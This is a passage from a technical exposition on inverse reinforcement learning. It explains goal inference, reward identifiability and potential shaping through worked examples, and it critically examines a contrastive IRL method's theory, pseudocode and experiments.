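If she makes more mistakes, the rival corners lose probability more slowly. But because she could walk on at any moment, each step she stays at a corner adds the same positive amount to that corner's log-odds, so its odds grow exponentially. Wantlin and colleagues show something similar with their simulated Ant, where the posterior concentrates on the true goal as the imitator sees more of the demonstration.

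### When the evidence runs out

At the unreliable bridge, the evidence can stop accumulating early. If we treat each attempt as a separate one-step choice, as before, each attempt to cross multiplies the odds for the far bank by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and each decision to stay divides them by the same number. A woman who wants the far bank adds 0.60 to the log-odds per choice on average, so she needs about eight choices to move the odds from even to 100 to 1.

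Once she is across, though, she can't leave, and her actions no longer depend on her goal. If her first attempt succeeds, the odds stay at 3.2 to 1 however long the observer watches. If she fails three times and then succeeds, they reach 100 to 1, because each attempt adds evidence about her goal.

In general, the odds for the true goal grow without limit if the divergences along the expert's path add up to infinity. If their sum is finite, the odds settle at a finite value. (Both statements hold with probability 1, as long as no single action can carry unlimited evidence, which a positive temperature and bounded rewards ensure.)

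An endless demonstration can therefore be as informative as any number of short ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if every state comes up infinitely often, the observer can learn the expert's whole policy by counting actions. This works if the expert can get from any state to any other, but it fails at the river, where there is no way back.

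### A fourth step for the traveller

After seeing the traveller take the path FFW, the observer's odds for the wedding over the flight are 1.62 to 1. The odds never reach 2 to 1, however careful the traveller is, because a perfect traveller whose goal is the flight has two best paths, FFW and HFF, while one whose goal is the wedding has only FFW.

The same counting works whenever outcomes are certain, the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting. If the demonstration is a best path under both goals, then as the temperature falls, the odds in favor of the true goal approach the number of best paths under the rival goal divided by the number under the true goal. If the demonstration is a best path only under the true goal, these odds grow without limit.

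With a fourth step, a traveller who has reached the wedding can stay there or board another flight. Each step at the goal still multiplies a path's weight by $x$.

| Path | Weight if the goal is the flight | Weight if the goal is the wedding |
|---|---|---|
| HHHH | $1$ | $1$ |
| HHHF | $x$ | $1$ |
| HHFF | $x^2$ | $1$ |
| HFFW | $x^2$ | $x$ |
| FFWW | $x^2$ | $x^2$ |
| FFWF | $x^3$ | $x$ |
| Total at $x = 10$ | 1311 | 123 |

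FFWW has weight 100 under both goals, so the odds for the wedding are $1311/123$, or 10.7 to 1. For any $x$ they are

$$\frac{x^3 + 3x^2 + x + 1}{x^2 + 2x + 3} = x + 1 - \frac{4x + 2}{x^2 + 2x + 3},$$

and they now grow without limit as the traveller becomes more careful.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the last choice. At the wedding, someone who wants to be there stays with probability $10/11$, and someone who loves flying stays with probability $1/11$, a ratio of 10. Boarding at the start contributes a factor of only 1.07, compared with 1.62 in the three-step world. With four steps, someone who loves flying also has a reason to board at the start, because he can then fly again at the end. If the expert does fly again, the path is FFWF, and the odds are 9.4 to 1 that the flight is the goal.

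We can also compare the two worlds before anyone travels. The average evidence from a wedding-goer's whole trip is the divergence between the path distributions of the two goals. This is 0.48 with three steps and 1.75 with four, so one four-step trip gives as much evidence, on average, as between three and four three-step trips.

### Goals that no behaviour separates

Suppose an airline assigns each passenger a window or an aisle seat by coin toss, and nobody can swap. A passenger who wants the window and one who wants the aisle have the same chance of getting their preferred seat by boarding. The goal reward $r_g(s,a)$ depends only on that chance, so it is the same for both passengers, and so is their behaviour. The observer could watch any number of departures without learning which seat a passenger prefers. The seat a passenger gets is no evidence either, because he didn't choose it.

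A second kind of tie is between rewards that arrive at different times. If a flight is split into two one-hour states, the second always follows the first. Discounting multiplies the second hour's reward by $\gamma$ because it arrives one step later. A reward of 1 for the first hour is therefore worth the same at boarding as a reward of $1/\gamma$ for the second, and both give the same policy.

This is a case of *potential shaping*. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and add

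$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory the additions cancel, apart from $-\Phi(s_0)$ at the start. Every trajectory from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the expert has no reason to act differently. To turn the first-hour reward into the second-hour one, give the second hour a potential of $-1/\gamma$ and every other state a potential of 0. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policies in every decision process.

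The two hours are not quite equivalent as goals, because a goal reward has a fixed scale and can't be set to $1/\gamma$. Wanting the second hour is like wanting the first with the reward multiplied by $\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, each departure is a separate choice between boarding and staying at home, and the desired hour is worth $\log 10$. Someone who wants the first hour then boards with probability 0.9091, and someone who wants the second boards with probability 0.9072. The observer would need about 210,000 such choices on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. A 1 per cent error in the assumed temperature would be enough to make the wrong hour fit perfectly.

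### The general theorems

Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy expert whose policy, discount factor and temperature the observer knows exactly. Pick any number $v(s)$ for each state. There is then exactly one reward that has $v$ as its soft value function and $\pi$ as its policy:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

As before, $r$ is the reward divided by the temperature. In the town, the unknown reward has 100 numbers. The policy provides 80 independent numbers, because the five probabilities at each corner add up to one. The remaining 20 are the values of $v$, which can be chosen freely. If two rewards have the same policy, subtracting their formulas leaves only the terms in $v$, which are the average effect of potential shaping. So for this kind of expert, shaping is the only ambiguity in $r(s,a)$.

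*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also covers rewards that depend on the next state. These add a second ambiguity, called *$S'$-redistribution*, in which the reward for one outcome of an action goes up and the reward for another goes down, but the average stays the same. When the woman steps onto the bridge, she gets across nine times in ten. Adding 1 to the reward for getting across and subtracting 9 from the reward for being turned back leaves her average reward unchanged, so she behaves as before. The window and aisle rewards differ in the same way.

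More demonstrations of the same policy can't remove these ambiguities, because the distribution of demonstrations depends on the reward only through the policy. Skalse and colleagues note that anything computed from an object leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the object itself does. To resolve the ambiguities, the observer needs another kind of information.

One source is a second environment. Cao and colleagues suppose that two experts share a reward but have different dynamics or discount factors. The observer can then recover the reward up to an added constant, if any reward fits both experts, provided the pair of environments is *value-distinguishing*. This means that

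$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only if at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. (The tildes mark the second environment.) Each side is a shaping term, so the condition excludes a change to the reward that both experts would fail to notice. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the failures in the same way: the reward remains ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward. For two versions of the town there would be 100 equations in 40 unknowns, so the condition holds if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two versions.

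A deadline can also help. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues study experts in deterministic worlds who have a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time (*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). At the last step the expert has no future to consider, so her choices reveal the immediate rewards of the actions in a state relative to one another. Her choices one step earlier also reflect the value of the state each action leads to.

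Cao and colleagues extend this result to uncertain outcomes and any known final reward. They require that the expert can reach every state from the start in the same number of steps, and that different action sequences divide her time among the states in sufficiently varied ways. For a deterministic world in which she can stay put at the start, they prove that one step more than the distance to the farthest state is enough. In the town without boats, the north-east corner is seven steps from the woman's home, so eight steps suffice. But the observer must know her policy at each of the eight steps, and a single walk doesn't provide that.

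The third result concerns rewards that depend only on the state. Two states are *linked* if both can follow the same state, or if a chain of linked states connects them. Cao and colleagues assume that transitions are deterministic, or at least that each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. They prove that a maximum-entropy expert's policy then determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The two hours of the flight are not linked, because only the second hour can follow the first. Adding $c$ to the reward for the first hour and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from the reward for the second therefore does not change anyone's behaviour.

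### What goals add

The agent receives the goal reward for arriving at $g$ on the next step, so the reward formally depends on the action. But a state-only reward of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ for being at $g$ gives the same policy, because it comes one step later and has the same value after discounting. The last theorem therefore applies to goals.

The town meets its conditions, even with the boats. At every corner the woman can stay or walk to a neighbouring corner, and the bridge connects the two sides of the river. The rewards for two different corners never differ by only a constant, so no two goals in the town give the same policy over an unlimited horizon. This is true even if the observer doesn't know the temperature, because rescaling the rewards can't make them agree.

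With the random seats, boarding can lead to either of two next states, and no other action distinguishes them, so the theorem doesn't apply. The restriction to goals doesn't help either.

In other cases, assuming that the reward is a goal removes much of the ambiguity. The reward for reaching the bakery has endless shaped versions that produce exactly the same walks, and the assumption rules them out without any evidence from the woman's behaviour. In Cao and colleagues' theorem, the evidence that rules them out comes from a second environment.

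### When an unresolved goal matters

According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about the reward is harmless if any two rewards that the data can't separate lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, if an airline assigns seats at random and the reward is used to imitate a passenger, the imitator can assume that the passenger prefers either window or aisle seats. It will board as often as the passenger does in both cases.

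If the airline starts letting passengers choose their seats, an imitator with the wrong goal will take the wrong seat every time, and nothing in the old demonstrations could have prevented it. The same problem arises if the plane adds a stop after the first hour where passengers can get off, because they can then fly the first hour without the second.

Rawat and Rust observe that economists who infer preferences mainly want to predict the effects of new policies, while IRL researchers mainly want to train machines from demonstrations. Economists therefore face the harmful kind of ambiguity more often. It also arises when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world.

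Even if the world doesn't change, an unresolved goal can make an imitator fail if the demonstration was too short. If the recording of the woman's walk stops as she reaches the bakery, six corners remain possible goals, and each needs a different policy. Sometimes only one of the possible wrong guesses does harm. In the three-step world, an imitator that assumes the goal is the wedding boards at once, which is also a best path if the goal is the flight. An imitator that assumes the goal is the flight, and tosses a coin to choose between its two best paths, misses the wedding half the time.

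### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If changing the environment can reveal a goal that the demonstration left unresolved, the observer may want to make that change before acting. Suppose a passenger can choose between window and aisle, and his preferred seat is worth $\log 10$ more to him than the other. Observing one free choice raises the log-odds of his true goal by 1.88 on average, while observing randomly allocated seats doesn't change them, however many there are.

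*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. The learner has a fixed list of environments with different dynamics and asks for a batch of demonstrations in one of them at a time. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner knows the temperature and has to estimate the weights.

For each environment, the algorithm measures how much the expert's policy would change if the weights changed slightly in each direction. The more the policy would change, the fewer demonstrations it takes to estimate the reward in that direction. If the policy wouldn't change at all, demonstrations in that environment can't help. This happens with potential shaping and with rewards at states that the expert can't reach.

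The learner first tries every environment, because it needs a rough estimate of the reward to judge which environments are informative. It then looks for the environment that would add the most information in some direction, relative to what it already has in that direction. Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds the loss in the worst environment on the list falls roughly as $1/n$, at a rate that doesn't depend on the list's length, although their bound on the initial phase does grow with the list. For an environment outside the list, some error can remain that no demonstrations from the list would remove.

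In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. Earlier work had also designed environments to reveal the reward, but without the method's statistical guarantees. Those guarantees require repeated batches, so the lesson for a single demonstration is to choose the environment well.

### Living with a set of rewards

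Sometimes the observer can't change the environment but can watch more people. Kim and colleagues (2026) keep the set of rewards under which every demonstrator is within a known distance of optimal. Suppose the first demonstrator always takes the woman's route, which covers five state-action pairs, and a second spends half its discounted time on other pairs. Adding the second demonstrator is sure to shrink the set if that demonstrator is less than $0.5/5 = 0.1$ short of optimal, with the rewards scaled to add up to one.

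Kim and colleagues also prove that the demonstrators don't have to be good, as long as the observer knows a bound on how suboptimal each one is and every badly wrong reward conflicts with at least one of these bounds. They measure error by how far the truly optimal policy could fall short of optimal under any remaining reward. A constant reward always remains, because every policy is optimal under it, so a low error doesn't mean that every remaining reward is useful. They also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy estimator stays wrong by a fixed amount while their error bound becomes arbitrarily small.

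Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three ways for an imitator to act in a new environment when more than one reward fits the demonstration. "Best-case" methods pick any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest possible loss. "On-average" methods minimise the average loss, weighting the rewards by a prior.

Suppose that, after the three-step traveller has taken the path FFW, an imitator can also take a new train that reaches the wedding within the first step. The train gives three steps at the wedding, and flying gives two in the air and one at the wedding. If the wedding and the flight are the only possible goals, either choice could earn two fewer steps of reward than the other, so a worst-case imitator tosses a coin. An on-average imitator uses the posterior probabilities, 0.62 for the wedding and 0.38 for the flight. It takes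 the train, because the train's expected reward is $3 \times 0.62$, or about 1.86 steps, and the plane's is $2 \times 0.38 + 0.62$, or about 1.38.

The average is also easy to compute. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward:

$$\sum_i w_i\, V^{\pi}(r_i) = V^{\pi}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, r_i\Big).$$

The imitator only has to plan once, using the average. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for this average, the *centroid*, over a bounded part of the feasible set.

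They also show that a prior that looks neutral about rewards may favour some behaviours over others. If every reward between $-1$ and $1$ is equally likely, some policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others, so the observer considers those policies more likely before seeing anything. They replace this prior with one under which the expert is equally likely to demonstrate any policy. Equal priors on goals have the same bias. In the two-step version of the town, the observer expects the woman to wander at random if her goal is any of the eleven corners out of reach, so an observer who gives every corner the same prior probability starts out 55 per cent sure that she will wander.

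## How a system can learn goal inference by practising alone

We can write down the goals and policies of a twenty-corner town by hand. A robot has to produce its own, and in contrastive IRL it does so by practising. Wantlin and colleagues repeat one loop until training converges. The agent proposes a goal, tries to reach it and stores the attempt. It then draws batches of steps from the store and updates four things:

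- a *critic*, which estimates how likely an action is to lead to a goal
- an estimate of how random the agent's later choices will be
- the goal-conditioned policy
- the inference model $q$

### Proposing goals

Wantlin and colleagues call their method for choosing goals GoalKDE. KDE stands for *kernel density estimation*, a standard way to turn a set of points into a smooth density by placing a bell curve on each point and adding the curves. GoalKDE applies this to the stored states and picks the one where the density is lowest.

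Suppose the store holds five positions on one street, at 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4 blocks, and each bell curve is one block wide. Ignoring a common factor, the density is 3.2 at blocks 0 and 1 and 1.0 at block 4, so the agent picks block 4 as its goal and heads there. On the way it will probably reach new states. It adds these to the store, and one of them is likely to be the next goal.

Every proposed goal is a state the agent has already visited, so it must be reachable. The agent may have got there by accident, though. For example, a robot that once landed on its back could spend its next attempt trying to land that way again.

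The pseudocode also has every parallel copy of the simulator choose its goal by minimizing the same density. Read literally, this gives all 1,024 copies in the basic Ant task the same goal at the same time. The goal prior that $q$ learns is then the mixture of goals that has built up in the store over many rounds.

Other methods train a second policy to propose goals for the first. Wantlin and colleagues say that these methods are effective in simple settings but can perform poorly when goals have many dimensions, and that the two policies need careful balancing. They treat GoalKDE as a replaceable part.

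### The contrastive critic

To reach goals, the agent has to know which actions lead where. In 2022, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can learn this by solving a classification problem. Take a state $s$ and an action $a$ from the store, along with two other states. One of them, $s_f^+$, came later in the same run. The other, $s_f^-$, came later in a randomly chosen run. The critic gives each a score $f$, and training maximises the average of

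$$\log \sigma\big(f(s,a,s_f^+)\big) + \log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(f(s,a,s_f^-)\big)\Big), \qquad \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}.$$

Here $\sigma(f)$ is the probability, according to the critic, that the state really did follow $s$ and $a$.

The later state $s_f^+$ is a random number of steps ahead. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is one step ahead 10 per cent of the time, two steps ahead 9 per cent of the time, and so on, each distance being 0.9 times as likely as the one before. This makes the critic's answer a value, because Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the value of an action under $r_g$ is the probability that a later state drawn this way is $g$. For example, if the woman reaches the bakery on her fourth step and stays, a later state drawn this way is the bakery with probability $0.9^3$, or 0.73, which is also her discounted total under the goal reward.

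We can work out the best possible score directly. After $s$ and $a$, the true later states include $s_f$ at rate $p(s_f \mid s,a)$, and the random ones include it at rate $p(s_f)$. The best classifier sets

$$\sigma(f^*) = \frac{p(s_f \mid s,a)}{p(s_f \mid s,a) + p(s_f)}, \quad\text{so}\quad f^*(s,a,s_f) = \log \frac{p(s_f \mid s,a)}{p(s_f)}.$$

Suppose an agent is at the corner below the bakery. The bakery makes up 30 per cent of the later states that follow a step north and 10 per cent of those that follow a step east, compared with 5 per cent of random later states. The scores are $\log 6 \approx 1.8$ for north and $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ for east, so an agent that wants the bakery should go north. Dividing by $p(s_f)$ doesn't affect this comparison, because $p(s_f)$ is the same for both actions.

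Contrastive IRL runs on JaxGCRL, a library that Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, built for fast experiments of this kind. Its standard loss is a matching problem. Each batch contains many state-action pairs, each with one later state from its own run. If $f_{ij}$ is the score of pair $i$ with later state $j$, training minimises

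$$-\sum_i \log \frac{e^{f_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{f_{ij}}} \;-\; \sum_i \log \frac{e^{f_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{f_{ji}}}.$$

The first half trains the critic to pick the right later state for each pair, and the second half trains it to pick the right pair for each later state. Both are needed because, with the first half alone, the critic could add any number to all the scores of a pair. That number could differ between actions, which would spoil the comparison between north and east.

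The critic still has a limitation that matters for the theory, because it describes what followed an action in the agent's past regardless of the agent's goal at the time. If the agent was heading for the bakery in half its runs through a corner and for the library in the other half, the critic averages over both. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore get the value of an average policy rather than the value of the policy for reaching the bakery.

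To prove that training on this average improves the policy, Eysenbach and colleagues add a filter. It discards a stretch of a run if the stretch's probability given the goal the agent was pursuing, divided by its probability given the state the agent actually reached, differs from 1 by more than $\epsilon$. In a finite world with a perfect critic, a round of training can then lower the expected reward by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 1.98. The reward can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing unless $\epsilon$ is much smaller. They leave the filter out of their main experiments because it can hurt performance. The repaired theorem requires a policy that is optimal for every goal, which is much more than this result guarantees.

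### The entropy term

A maximum-entropy expert also values the randomness of its future choices, which the critic leaves out. Contrastive learning can't estimate this value, because entropy isn't a state that a run might reach. Wantlin and colleagues add a network that learns it by *temporal-difference* updates. After each stored step, the network moves its estimate towards the entropy of the next choice plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the choices after that.

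The policy then maximises the average of

$$\exp\big(f(s,a,g)\big) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s,g),$$

with the estimate of later entropy added to the first term. Averaged over actions, $-\log \pi$ is the entropy of the current choice.

The division by $p(g)$ is no longer harmless here. The best critic has $\exp(f^*) = Q_g(s,a)/p(g)$, where $Q_g$ is the value under the goal reward. The reward is therefore divided by $p(g)$ but the entropy term is not, which is equivalent to using a temperature of $\alpha\, p(g)$. If the bakery makes up 5 per cent of the later states in the store and the north-east corner 1 per cent, the agent's temperature when heading for the corner is a fifth of its temperature when heading for the bakery. The theorem requires the agent to practise at the experts' temperature, and there is no reason for experts to act less randomly when heading for places that the agent has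 seldom visited.

### One factor per step

A model that infers the goal from a whole trajectory needs a large input, and the length of that input varies. Wantlin and colleagues instead use what they call a mean-field form, with one factor for each step:

$$q(g \mid \tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} q(g \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The same small network supplies every factor. It takes a state and an action and returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian over goals. Multiplying Gaussians gives another Gaussian after rescaling. For a one-dimensional goal, if step $t$ gives mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, the product has

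$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_t \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_t \frac{\mu_t}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The inferred goal is an average of the goals that the individual steps suggest, with more weight given to the more precise steps. This works for a demonstration of any length, including one still in progress.

At test time, the network processes each step of the demonstration, the system multiplies the factors, and the policy receives the most probable goal, all of which is quick. Wantlin and colleagues imagine a household robot that learns a new chore this way from one demonstration. The robot acts on a single goal and discards the rest of the posterior, so after the path FFW it would go to the wedding and ignore the 38 per cent probability that the goal was the flight.

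The Gaussian is also a restriction, because it has only one peak. Suppose a demonstration stops at a fork, with one likely goal ten metres to the left and another ten metres to the right. The best single Gaussian peaks midway between them, so the robot would head for a spot that is unlikely to be the expert's goal.

### Does the product contain the true posterior?

Wantlin and colleagues state a corollary: without loss of generality, models of the mean-field form include the true posterior. Gaussians are too narrow a family for that, but we can set them aside and let each factor be any distribution over goals. When outcomes are certain, the posterior is

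$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto \frac{p(g)}{Z_g} \prod_{t=0}^{T} e^{r_g(s_t,a_t)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \left[\left(\frac{p(g)}{Z_g}\right)^{\frac{1}{T+1}} e^{r_g(s_t,a_t)}\right].$$

So it does split into one factor per step, as the corollary says, provided we rescale the product at the end. One small problem is that $Z_g$ depends on the starting state and the number of steps, and the network receives neither as input. The causal version of the model avoids this because its factors are the action probabilities $\pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)$, which don't contain $Z_g$, but it needs a policy that doesn't change as a deadline approaches.

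The trouble is that these factors are not what the notation $q(g \mid s_t, a_t)$ suggests. The probability of a goal given one step is a different quantity, and the traveller's world shows the difference. Let each step at the goal multiply a path's weight by 10, as before, and treat the first and second steps of the flight as different states. Outcomes are certain, so a state and action amount to the state they lead to. If the agent practises the three goals equally often, the factors for the path FFW are as follows. (Home gets the small remainder.)

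| Step | Exact factor: flight | Exact factor: wedding | Goal given this step alone: flight | Goal given this step alone: wedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Flies on | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Arrives at the wedding | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The exact factors reproduce the posterior probability of the wedding, 0.62, while the single-step probabilities give 0.57. In this world only someone who boards at once can reach the wedding, so the last step alone contains all the evidence in the path. Multiplying by the other two factors counts some of that evidence again, in a weaker form, because travellers who board late pass through the same states and most of them love flying.

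The training determines which set of factors the network learns. If training maximises the log of the rescaled product, the exact factors are the best solution. But the formula as written omits the rescaling, so its log is a sum with one term per step, and each term is largest when its factor is the probability of the goal given that step alone. The pseudocode also leads the network to learn these single-step probabilities, because it trains on separate state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories.

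### Evidence counted many times

An error of 0.05 is tolerable, but the error can be much larger in longer demonstrations. In the unreliable bridge example, a woman who wants the far bank tries to cross with probability 0.760, one who wants the near bank tries with probability 0.240, and nobody who gets across can come back. If an agent practises both goals equally often in ten-step runs with these probabilities, it spends an average of 7.4 steps on the far bank when that is the goal and 4.0 when it isn't. Each step there therefore multiplies the odds that the far bank is the goal by 1.85.

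Now the observer watches a ten-step demonstration in which the first attempt succeeds. The attempt contributes a factor of 1.37, and the nine steps on the far bank contribute $1.85^9$. The product favours the far bank by about 350 to 1, while the correct odds are still 3.2 to 1.

Each factor also contains the goal prior, so a ten-step demonstration counts the prior ten times. Even three steps distort the result. At the airfield where two-thirds of passengers come for the ride, multiplying the single-step probabilities after FFW gives the flight a probability of 0.86, but the exact value is 0.55.

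With Gaussians, the repetition makes the combined estimate too precise. If a hundred steps each give a Gaussian with a spread of one metre, their product can have a spread of ten centimetres, even if the last ninety-nine steps added nothing to the first. The peak may still be in the right place, which is enough for an imitator that only needs the most probable goal, but one that has to decide whether to ask for a second demonstration also needs an accurate spread.

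There is an exact repair under the causal version. Train a second network on the same practice runs to give $q(g \mid s)$, the probability of the goal given only the state, and divide by it:

$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g) \prod_{t=0}^{T} \frac{q(g \mid s_t, a_t)}{q(g \mid s_t)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, each ratio equals $\pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)$ divided by the average probability of the action in that state, which is the same for every goal. Being on the far bank adds no evidence, because both networks give the same answer there, while the attempt to cross gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2 to 1. The prior enters the calculation only once. As with the exact factorisation, this requires a policy that doesn't depend on the time left.

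### Reached goals and commanded goals

The theorem applies only if $q$ trains on *commanded* goals, those the policy was pursuing. The pseudocode instead passes one batch of *reached* goals, drawn from later in each run, to all four updates, including the one for $q$.

Reached goals are the right choice for training the critic, because it has to learn what follows an action, and the store records that whatever the agent was trying to do. Bortkiewicz and colleagues train both the critic and the policy on reached goals. But $q$ has to learn what an agent was trying to do, which reached goals don't record. With enough training on them, $q(g \mid s,a)$ would become $p(s_f = g \mid s,a)$. The critic already provides this distribution, which equals $\exp(f^*)\,p(s_f)$, so the inference network would be redundant.

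In the traveller's world, the result would be overconfident. Suppose we draw the later states evenly from the rest of each run. The factor for boarding then gives the flight 0.79 and the wedding 0.21, because most of the later states are in the air. The factor for the last step gives the wedding a probability of 1, because the wedding is the only state that follows, so the product of the factors also gives it a probability of 1. Yet 38 per cent of the travellers who take this path came for the flight, and the system would infer the wrong goal for all of them.

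The substitution does less harm when the agent reaches its goal quickly and stays there. In the woman's four-step walk, the bakery makes up 73 per cent of the later states with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 97 per cent with $\gamma = 0.99$. Wantlin and colleagues note that in three of their tasks (Ant, Reacher and Pusher) the agent can reach every goal and stay there. In a task such as throwing a ball to a certain height, the ball is at that height only for a moment, and most later states give little information about the goal.

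The paper's main text describes using commanded goals, with trajectories from the trained policy. The pseudocode seems to use the other kind of goal. It is unclear which kind the released code uses to train $q$.

### Practice that is too perfect, and not perfect enough

Wantlin and colleagues report a temperature of $\alpha = 0.00001$, which makes the theory's maximum-entropy expert an almost perfect optimiser. In the town with $\gamma = 0.9$, even an endless series of completely random choices would add only 0.00016 to an objective that the goal reward can raise to 1. Arriving at the bakery one step late lowers the objective by 0.073. Dividing this by $\alpha$ gives 7,290, so the modelled woman is $e^{7290}$ times less likely to choose an action that delays her by one step than one that doesn't. The division by $p(g)$ makes her even less likely to choose the delay.

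This undermines the inference in two ways. First, the agent may not split its runs evenly between equally good paths. For a very careful traveller, the odds for the wedding after FFW should be 2 to 1, provided the agent's flight runs split evenly between the two best paths. But with such a small $\alpha$, an even split gains the agent only about 0.000007 over always taking the same path, so training could easily fail to produce one. If the agent always boards at once when its goal is the flight, $q$ will learn odds of 1 to 1, and if it always waits a step, $q$ will learn that FFW means the wedding for certain.

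A human demonstrator might also make mistakes that a fully trained agent at this temperature never would, such as staying at home for two steps and then boarding. The network would have no examples of such a path.

In practice, the store contains mistakes because it includes attempts from before the agent had learned to reach its goals. These mistakes don't follow the maximum-entropy pattern, in which errors that lose more reward are rarer. Suppose half the stored runs come from an early policy that boards or stays at random whatever its goal, and the other half come from the ideal policy in the table above. After FFW, the best inference from the whole trajectory gives the wedding a probability of 0.46, down from 0.62. The probability of home rises from almost zero to 0.18, because the early policy often boarded when its goal was to stay at home.

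Much of this would be easy to fix. After training the policy, the agent could draw new goals, run the policy at a realistic temperature and train $q$ on those runs with their commanded goals. This may require a separate policy, since one trained at $\alpha = 0.00001$ doesn't make realistic mistakes. It would take little computing time, as Bortkiewicz and colleagues report that an experiment of ten million steps takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

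### Learning the inference from experts

Two methods from 2019, PEMIRL by Yu and colleagues and SMILe by Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, avoid some of these problems by learning from expert data. Both learn a model that infers the task, and a reward that depends on the task. They are forms of *meta-IRL*, which uses demonstrations of many tasks to learn how to infer the reward in a new one. According to Wantlin and colleagues, both learn the reward by *adversarial* IRL, in which a second network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's and the policy learns to fool it.

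Like contrastive IRL, both methods can imitate a new demonstration at test time without further training. But someone must first collect demonstrations of many tasks, and Wantlin and colleagues consider adversarial training less stable than contrastive training. An advantage of these methods is that the mixture of tasks comes from experts rather than from a robot's exploration. The learned reward can also adapt to how these experts behave, and it doesn't have to be for reaching a state.

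These methods infer a task variable that is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning, whereas contrastive IRL infers a state. A person who sees that the robot has inferred "library" instead of "bakery" can correct the robot before it sets off.

A small amount of expert data could also help contrastive IRL without changing how it trains. Given a batch of unlabelled demonstrations, an observer can compute the goal posterior for each one, average the posteriors to get a new prior, and repeat until the prior stops changing. At the airfield, this would gradually reveal that most passengers come for the ride, without any passenger having to state a goal. The method works only if the prior is the only source of miscalibration in the initial posteriors, so the errors from repeated evidence and the beginner's mistakes would have to be corrected first.

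## What the experiments found

Wantlin and colleagues tested contrastive IRL in simulation, on two robot arms, the four-legged Ant and a set of mazes.

| Task | What the expert does | Numbers in a state | Numbers in an action | Practice steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target | 11 | 2 | 20 million |
| Pusher | Pushes an object across a surface with an arm | 23 | 7 | 60 million |
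| Ant | Walks to a position on the ground | 29 | 8 | 30 million |
| PointMaze | Steers a point through one of three mazes | 4 | 2 | 40 to 120 million |

The experts in these tasks were policies that Wantlin and colleagues trained by contrastive reinforcement learning, the same method that produces the imitator's policy. Unlike the imitator, the experts practised on the true distribution of test goals. The researchers drew 2,000 goals from this distribution, recorded the expert heading for each one, and had the imitator copy each recording. The *imitation score* is the imitator's total reward divided by the expert's average, so a score of 1 means the imitator did as well as the expert.

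This choice of expert makes the test easier. The repaired theorem requires experts to behave like the model, and these experts each had a single goal, acted in the imitator's simulator and learned by nearly the same algorithm. A high score shows that the system can imitate demonstrators much like itself.

Wantlin and colleagues also trained each type of policy from only one random seed. Averaging over 2,000 goals measures that one policy's score precisely. For example, if the scores for single goals have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{2000}$, which is less than 0.01. But a second training run could produce a better or worse policy, a well-known problem in reinforcement learning. Small gaps between methods could therefore be due to chance, though large ones are probably real.

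### Comparisons with other imitators

The simplest baseline is a nearest-neighbour rule, which at each step finds the demonstrated state closest to the current one and repeats the action the expert took there. It worked adequately on Reacher but scored below 0.2 on tasks with larger states and actions. The main baseline is the FB representation with the visit rule, which averages the backward factor $B$ over the demonstration. Contrastive IRL scored higher than either baseline on both easy and hard tasks.

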